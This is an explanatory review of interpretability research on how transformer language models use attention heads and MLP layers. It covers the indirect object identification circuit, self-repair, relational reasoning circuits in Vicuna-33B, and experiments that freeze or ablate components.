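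Removing all the strong context matching heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy and made their induction heads worse at choosing the right successor. Removing random heads had a much smaller effect. Saanum and colleagues also found signs of the same circuit in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

They interpret the circuit as discovering the hidden contexts that generate the sequence. The experiments equally support a more modest interpretation, that the heads match a longer stretch of preceding text and copy what followed it. The probes detect whether two consecutive chunks are the same, which a model can determine by comparing tokens, without a separate label for each type of chunk. Under this interpretation, the model still replays earlier text but is much better at choosing which part to replay.

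The same heads also seem to help with ordinary text. In one prompt, someone visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge. The prompt then says that seeing the Alamo made the person realise how much they liked "San", and stops there. A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. This difference held on average across 32 such prompts. The words just before the final "San" don't repeat those before "San Antonio", so an exact match on preceding tokens can't explain the late head's preference. The test doesn't show whether the model connects the Alamo with San Antonio through the prompt or through what it learned in training.

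## How does a model answer queries that need exclusion or background knowledge?

A model can answer a query that needs exclusion by finding the item to rule out and turning attention away from it. For example, the answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the name that isn't John. When a query needs background knowledge, the model can find the relevant item in the prompt and then output a fact it learned about that item in training. "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" needs background knowledge because the prompt doesn't include the fact that dogs are animals.

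### The circuit for Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They call the task indirect object identification because the model must name the last clause's indirect object, Mary, rather than its subject, John. On sentences from 15 templates with random names, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

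*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two figures may measure different things, because Wang and colleagues got 99.3% by comparing only the two names' scores, regardless of whether some other word scored higher.

The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", the token after it. Their outputs record that the name has appeared before, and where.
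2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this record.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to names and copy them to the output. The record changes their queries so that they avoid "John" and attend mostly to "Mary".

The second step uses value composition and the third uses query composition. In total, the circuit has 26 heads:

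| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" onto "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

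Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the one to the name movers' queries, and holds the other heads at their original outputs. Ordinary activation patching, by contrast, affects everything downstream of a head. The replacement outputs came from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so there was no repeated name to rule out.

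### Which John to avoid

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the position of the first "John". To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with other names or with the first two names in the opposite order. The result was close to a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

$P$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to Mary's position. $N$ is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it contains an unrelated name and −1 if it contains Mary's. With the right position and an unrelated name, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. When both signals pointed to Mary, the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than the name. The position signal also seems to be relative,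 because adding text at the start of the sentence, which moved both Johns equally, had no effect.

In literal induction, a head that attends to "went" would promote "went" as the next token, but here the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that changing the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as changing that information in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. They didn't work out how the induction heads convey a position.

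Since the circuit detects repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives her something, the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

### Backup heads and negative heads

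When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name. The researchers called eight of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others copied both names equally or mainly tracked John.

The backup heads explain only part of this. The intact model also has two negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" and lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of them, head 7 in layer 10, works in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does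 except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. So the head responds to predictions of a repeated word, unlike the brake heads in Gao and Gao's label task, which lower the score of whichever label came last.

In the sentence about Mary, the name movers' correct prediction triggers the suppression, so the negative heads have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1. If removing the name movers also ended the suppression, the total would fall from 2 to 0, a drop of 2 rather than 3, even without any backup heads. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the negative heads.

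Such compensation, known as self-repair, isn't limited to one task or model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it for whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on general text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the part of that logit that the head contributes directly. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

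Part of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from other heads. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so what remains is divided by a smaller number. If the right token has a logit of 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Total self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

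Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

A small drop after ablating a head therefore doesn't show that the intact model makes little use of it. Measuring each head's direct effect on the output identifies the name movers but misses heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Removing one class of heads at a time and adding up the effects can also give the wrong total, because the negative heads' contribution depends on the name movers.

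### How much the circuit explains

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages and left the MLP layers intact. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score. So a circuit can match the score without including everything the model uses.

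They therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results, which should be similar if the circuit is complete. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the results up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so it isn't clear what the circuit lacks.

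The circuit also varies between models of the same design. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of heads at the last token that is sufficient when researchers swap the heads' outputs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads reached a threshold of 0.9, while no pair scored above 0.466. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads, while five models of the same size that differed from one another only in their random seeds needed two or three.

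*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares two model families by counting how many attention heads must be ablated to remove 80% of the logit difference. Pythia models give each head its own keys and values, whereas Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Model size made little difference to the count, which was two to five for the three Pythia models and one for each of the three Qwen2.5 models.

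Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads, but notes that the two families also differ in their training. There are other reasons for caution. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head can't do the whole task because it is in the first layer, where attention can compare only the raw tokens. Ablating that layer also destroyed most of these models' factual recall, which suggests general damage. The control ablation doesn't rule this out, because it used a head from a middle layer. Four of the six models also had a logit difference below 0.6, so they preferred the right name only slightly.

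### The relational loop

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, combined exclusion and background knowledge in a set of tasks called Generalized Associative Recall. They start from the observation that the items in such a query form a loop. In "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", with the answer "animal", the loop has four links:

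1. The second "Mary" is the same person as the first.
2. The first "Mary" has a dog, according to the prompt.
3. A dog is a kind of animal, as the model knows from training.
4. The last sentence connects "animal" back to the second "Mary".

The answer is predictable because it completes a loop of links. In ordinary associative recall, the first and third links both connect identical items. For example, the model matches "C" to an earlier "C" and repeats the 4 that followed it. Ni and colleagues make the task harder by replacing one or both of these links with other relations. For instance, if the last sentence begins "So the girl has a kind of", the model must also know that Mary is usually a girl's name.

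A negated query requires exclusion. If the prompt ends with "So Mary doesn't have a kind of", the answer is "fruit", because John has the apple. Ni and colleagues describe this as subtracting one set from another, and they see the task with Mary and John the same way, as {Mary, John} − {John} = {Mary}. Mary doesn't have a piano or a car either, so "fruit" is the right answer only among the kinds of things in the prompt. To make this clearer, the prompts included a list of possible answers and one solved example.

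### Scores from 2024

The full set has 384 tasks. Half ask for the missing word, and half ask whether a complete statement is true. Most prompts list three people or other items with their attributes. Ni and colleagues tested ten models, and GPT-4 did best with an average accuracy of 71.5%. Every model they report scored below 40% on the hardest tasks, which combined negation with two links that required background knowledge. Changing the word order affected accuracy much less.

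Ni and colleagues also compared the hardest tasks with the simpler skills those tasks combine. The gap in accuracy was 43 percentage points for Vicuna-7B, 44 for Vicuna-33B and 50 for Llama-3-70B. They conclude that the gap grows with size in the Llama family, which includes the Vicuna models. However, Llama-3-70B belongs to a later generation, so size isn't the only difference. GPT-4's gap was 43 points, the same as Vicuna-7B's.

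GPT-4 applied the relation to the wrong item in 79 of 100 sampled errors on missing-word tasks, for example by answering "fruit" when only a dog fitted the question. The other 21 answers were synonyms such as "pet" that could count as correct. Vicuna-33B chose the wrong item in 88 of 100 cases. The models could usually identify each item's category but had trouble selecting the right item.

The GPT-4 version dates from April 2024, so its results don't indicate how current models would do. The comparison between models was also uneven, because GPT-4 had to produce the right word, while an open model passed a missing-word question if it gave the right answer a probability above one third.

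### How Vicuna-33B finds the answer

Ni and colleagues then traced the circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, a model with 60 layers and 52 heads in each. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of many patches from gradients instead of running the model again for each one. For the query about Mary's dog, the main path is as follows:

1. Induction heads at the second "Mary" attend to "dog" and copy information about it. These heads are more flexible than literal induction heads, because "dog" doesn't have to come directly after the first "Mary".
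2. Other heads carry this information from "Mary" to the end of the prompt.
3. "Pre-predicting" heads at the end use it to attend to "dog", which helps later "predicting" heads attend there too.
4. The predicting heads output "animal" instead of "dog". (MLP layers may also help to supply this fact.)

The heads that predict the answer differed between queries about a thing's kind, a thing's use and a city's country, but several of the earlier heads were the same for all three. The model evidently reuses much of the lookup and turns the item into an answer with different heads.

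Heads that respond to the solved example's answer also pass a signal to the end of the prompt, where it strengthens the attention in steps 2 and 3.

In negative tasks, a different set of heads attends from the second "Mary" to the other person, John. The model carries information about John to the end of the prompt, where the predicting heads use it to attend to "apple". Another head attends to "not". GPT-2 small excludes a name by keeping the name movers from attending to it, whereas Vicuna-33B also uses heads that attend directly to the alternative.

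Ni and colleagues traced two negative tasks, and in both the model only had to name the item itself, as in completing "So Mary doesn't have" with "apple". They didn't trace any missing-word task that needs both negation and background knowledge, the kind on which the models did worst.

Other studies of negation also found mechanisms besides suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B move information about "not" to the word it applies to and build a new representation of the negated concept, and that this matters more than lowering the scores of wrong answers. Some heads in late layers still promote the answer to the positive version of the question, which causes errors. A head's effect can also depend on the dataset. According to *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), removing certain heads made GPT-2 small less sensitive to negation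 on one dataset but more sensitive on another.

### Heads that signal true and false

When Vicuna-33B judges a statement such as "Mary has a kind of animal", four heads in layers 14 and 15 are especially important. Ni and colleagues call two of them True heads and two False heads. All four attend from "animal" to "Mary" within the statement.

The True and False heads compare two routes through the loop. Starting from "animal", earlier heads find the dog and its owner. Starting from "Mary", other heads find the first "Mary" and her dog. If both routes lead to the same pair, the True heads become active. For "Mary has a kind of fruit", the first route leads to John and his apple, and the second to Mary and her dog, so the False heads become active. It is less clear how a False head gives a high attention score to two pairs that don't match, because attribution patching shows only which inputs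 matter. MLP layers and another head then turn the signal into "Yes" or "No" at the end of the prompt.

Ni and colleagues tested these heads by controlling their attention. When the right answer was "Yes", they forced the True heads to attend as expected and switched off the False heads. When it was "No", they did the reverse. Intervening on the corresponding heads in each model raised average accuracy on three tasks by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B.

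The opposite test is more informative, because it shows how far the heads can override a correct judgement. Vicuna-33B was right on 330 of 500 sampled statements. When Ni and colleagues activated the wrong type of head and switched off the right one, 131 of those 330 answers flipped, which lowered accuracy on them from 100% to 60%. About half of the "Yes" answers changed, but only a third of the "No" answers. The heads influence the judgement, but most answers didn't change, so the model must have other sources of the same information.

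The experiments on the other heads used two kinds of intervention. The strong version put all of a head's attention on the correct token. The weak version gave it the attention weights of whichever head in the model came closest to doing so. The strong version brought Vicuna-33B close to Llama-3-70B on affirmative missing-word tasks and on true-or-false tasks, and above it on negative missing-word tasks. The weak version helped less. Both require knowing the correct token in advance, so they show that the model can use correct attention but not how it would find that token by itself.

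Finally, Ni and colleagues tested whether the True and False heads respond to truth more generally. They trained a small classifier on just the four heads' activations. It reached 87% accuracy on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another and 86% on simple factual statements, where guessing would give 50%. Vicuna-33B itself scored 97% and 90%. As with any probe, the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. They also left out the factual dataset's negated statements, so the test doesn't cover statements that combine stored knowledge with "not".

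## What do MLP layers contribute?

The usual account is that attention moves information between positions and MLP layers then transform it. In the query about Mary's dog, for instance, attention finds "dog" and MLP layers may help turn it into "animal". The architecture guarantees that attention does the moving, because no other component reads from other positions. The claim about MLP layers concerns what models learn, and tests of it have given conflicting results.

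### Why a rule might need an MLP layer

Suppose a prompt states that Tom's mother is Ann and Ann's brother is Pete, then asks how Pete is related to Tom. An MLP layer can't combine "mother" with "brother" until a head has copied one word to the other's position, or both to the end of the prompt. (The networks without attention that learned abstract patterns avoided this problem because they received all the tokens as one vector.)

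The model then needs a rule that turns two relations into a third. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) lists many such rules, including

$$\text{uncle}(A,B) \leftarrow \text{father}(A,C) \wedge \text{brother}(C,B)$$

which means that if C is A's father and B is C's brother, then B is A's uncle.

Attention adds the vectors it copies. If every later step were linear, the score of an answer $z$ would be a number for the first relation $x$ plus a number for the second relation $y$, or $a_z(x)+b_z(y)$. This can work, because only the highest score matters. For example, "uncle" could get one point if the first relation is "mother" and one if the second is "brother". But "brother" needs points for the same two words, since a mother's son and a sister's brother are both brothers, so the two answers would tie for "mother's brother".

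Different weights might break that tie, but for some rules no weights work. Suppose a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy both count as friends, while a friend's enemy and an enemy's friend count as enemies. If $d(x,y)$ is the score of "friend" minus the score of "enemy", adding separate numbers for the two words implies

$$d(F,F)+d(E,E)=d(F,E)+d(E,F)$$

The left side has to be positive and the right side negative, so the rule needs a nonlinear step. An MLP layer can perform this step using units such as $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$, where $x$ is 1 if the first word is "enemy", $y$ is 1 if the second is, and each is otherwise 0. This unit is active only for an enemy's enemy.

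This argument is about what MLP layers would be useful for, and trained models may do something else. Attention is nonlinear too, since it multiplies queries by keys and applies softmax. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single attention layer without an MLP can memorise more examples the more heads it has. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) also concludes that attention can store associations. A model could therefore keep a table of family relations in its attention weights.

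Some relations may not need a nonlinear step. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that for some relations, one linear map from the subject's vector closely approximates how a language model arrives at the related item, but for other relations the model knew, no such map worked. Each map covers only one fixed relation, whereas the question about Pete requires applying the second relation to the first, and both come from the prompt.

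### Evidence from arithmetic

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) provides more direct evidence of a transforming step. The experiments changed the numbers in a question and measured how much each component contributed to the change in the model's prediction. Some changes gave a different result, while others kept it the same, as when 14 + 18 replaced 25 + 7. A component that carries the numbers should matter in both cases, while one that carries the result should matter only when the result changes.

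At the last token, MLP layers around layer 20 had a large effect when the result changed and a much smaller one when it stayed the same, which fits the second description. Early layers at the numbers' positions mattered in both cases. This is what one would expect if attention gathers the numbers and MLP layers combine them, but the MLP layers might instead be passing on a result that an earlier component computed.

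The evidence on family relations is less specific. Curth and colleagues' experiments on family stories compared layers with each other, so they don't separate the effects of attention and MLPs. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) reports that four models solved family problems more often when the prompt used ordinary kinship words than when it used invented terms with definitions. The models may have relied on stored knowledge about words like "uncle", but accuracy alone doesn't show which components hold that knowledge.

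### Removing MLP layers

Skipping the MLP layers barely affected the small two-hop model at any stage of training, so Guo and colleagues conclude that these layers had learned nothing useful. The answer in this task is always a token from the prompt, so the model only has to find and copy it. The result shows that a model can do two searches in a row without MLP layers, but it doesn't settle whether a model needs them to apply a rule such as "a parent's brother is an uncle".

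*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports results that seem to suggest the opposite. In each of eight small open models, he set the output of the strongest induction head to zero and measured the damage to copying, then did the same with the MLP in the same layer. He also removed 24 random heads from each model, one at a time. The last column shows how many standard deviations the damage from removing the induction head was above the average for random heads.

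| Model | Damage without the head | Damage without the MLP | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

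Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the induction head in five of the eight models. In those five, removing the induction head was not clearly worse than removing a random head, perhaps because other heads could do the same job. In the other three, removing the induction head was clearly worse than removing a random head, and also worse than removing the MLP.

Even a large drop, such as the one in Pythia-70M, doesn't show that the MLP performs the match, which requires reading earlier positions. Removing the MLP can also damage copying because later layers may need its output, or because it may convert the copied token into a form that the unembedding can use. Setting its output to zero also gives later layers vectors unlike those they received in training. An MLP layer is much larger than a single head, and the experiment didn't compare it with other MLP layers to measure how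 much of the damage was general. Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction heads contribute to copying, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

An MLP layer can also support a match by preparing the vectors that later heads compare. This may happen in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit contains only heads, but when Wang and colleagues ablated the first MLP layer, the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Ablating any other single MLP layer had little effect, but ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") to −1.1. The test of whether the circuit is sufficient left the MLP layers in place, so it shows only that the 26 heads are enough when the MLP layers still work.

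### Training with one component frozen

Ablation removes a part that the rest of the model has learned to rely on. Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing a component at its random initial weights and training the rest of the model, which can then adapt. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci et al., 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with three such variants. One had frozen MLP layers, another had frozen query and key matrices, and the third had fixed random numbers in place of attention weights, so its attention pattern did not depend on the text.

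| Task | Ordinary | Frozen MLPs | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| k-hop task | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trainable weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

The first two tasks require information from the prompt, and the model with frozen MLPs did them almost perfectly. Its MLP layers didn't need to learn anything for these tasks, but they still applied a random nonlinear function, so freezing them isn't the same as removing them. Freezing the MLPs did the most harm in the third task, where the model had to store about 262,000 random associations in its weights.

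Freezing the MLPs also halved the number of trainable weights, which would by itself reduce how much the model can memorise. But the model also stored less per trainable weight, so having fewer of them doesn't fully explain the reduction. Training the queries and keys raised storage per weight from 2.25 to 2.98 bits, and Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP layers work together to memorise.

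The model with frozen queries and keys still formed induction heads. Its query and key matrices were random, but training could shape the vectors they multiplied so that the right pairs matched. This is impossible with fixed attention, because the attention weights don't depend on the text. Associative recall thus requires attention that depends on the input, but the query and key matrices don't need to be trained.

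The model with fixed attention did solve some other problems perfectly, including addition modulo 599. The numbers in these problems are always in the same places, so the model doesn't have to search for them and only has to bring them together and combine them, much as it would combine "mother" and "brother". These tests didn't include the model with frozen MLPs, though, so they don't show that the combining depends on what the MLP layers learn.

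### When MLP layers compete with the prompt

Besides transforming attention's output, an MLP layer can promote tokens that often follow the current one. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies what happens when these associations conflict with the prompt. It adapts a task from Bietti and colleagues in which the "correct" successors of trigger tokens change from one sequence to the next. In the adapted version, half the time the trigger is followed instead by a generic token that is the same in all sequences, like "the" after "to".

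A two-layer transformer learned to give the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as the data required. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the correct successor to about 0.98. The MLP had stored the link from the trigger to the generic token, while the second layer's attention went only to places where the correct successor had followed the trigger.

The model learned the generic token first. Chen, Bruna and Bietti explain this with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. After a single training step from zero, the feed-forward layer favors the generic token by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, the share of triggers followed by that token. At the same learning rate, attention favors it by only about $\alpha/N$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, because untrained attention averages over the whole text. Attention needs on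 the order of $N$ sequences to learn the link between the trigger and the generic token reliably, while the feed-forward layer needs only a few.

But this division isn't necessary, because in a model without MLPs, the attention layer's value matrix stored both kinds of information. The generic token was in a separate part of the matrix that the researchers could remove. The definitions also make the division more likely, since a distributional association depends only on the last token, which an MLP layer can already read. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether MLP layers apply a rule to several items that attention has gathered.

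Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, construct a two-layer transformer in which the two sources simply add up. If the last token is $q$, the score of a possible next token $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v)=\text{context}(v)+\log \pi(v\mid q)$$

where the first term comes from the induction head and $\pi(v\mid q)$ is how often $v$ followed $q$ in training. The MLP stores these frequencies as a table with one entry for each possible last token. Suppose the induction head gives "pie" 4 points and "jam" 2, but "loves" was followed by "pie" 1% of the time in training and by "jam" 20% of the time. The MLP adds −4.6 for "pie" and −1.6 for "jam", so "jam" wins by 0.4 to −0.6. In this example the MLP changes the answer without taking any part in the match.

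Chen, Bruna and Bietti saw a similar conflict in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. When they kept only the strongest components of some of its MLP weight matrices, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, at one point in training, the same method raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the".

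On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one solved example. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%, so the discarded components evidently did more than promote generic words.

MLP layers may also have supplied "Spain" in the first place. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that blocking the contribution of MLP layers at the last token of the subject ("Madrid" here) greatly weakened recall of stored facts in some layers, while blocking attention there made little difference. One MLP layer could therefore help retrieve a fact at one position while another favours a generic word at the next.

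### What studies of heads leave open

Many circuit studies examine only attention heads. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) do so in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* because earlier work describes MLP layers as stores of factual knowledge. They found that about 3% of heads retrieve the facts and rules for individual reasoning steps. Removing the heads they identified greatly reduced accuracy on logic problems but only slightly reduced it on a general knowledge test.

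This shows that the heads are important, but not that they perform the whole computation. A head's output depends on the vectors it reads, and earlier MLP layers have already changed those vectors. Patching the output into another prompt therefore also transfers whatever the MLP layers contributed to it. The same limitation applies to the symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues identified by patching one head at a time.

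Li and Webb's binding experiments in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* have a related limitation. Patching whole layers had a large effect in the first layer at the attributes' positions, but these patches included attention and MLP output together. The finer tests covered only heads at the final position, so the experiments don't show how much of the first-layer effect came from the MLP.

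*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a method that could separate the contributions of the attention and MLP layers. Researchers train a model on one set of sequences, then on a second set until it forgets the first. They then combine the new attention weights with the MLP weights saved after the first round. If the MLP layers store the sequences, the combined model should recall some of the first set. Researchers could test relational rules the same way by training a model on one table of invented family relations and then on another. If restoring the earlier MLP weights made the model follow the first table again for families it had not seen in training, the rules would be at least partly in the MLP layers.
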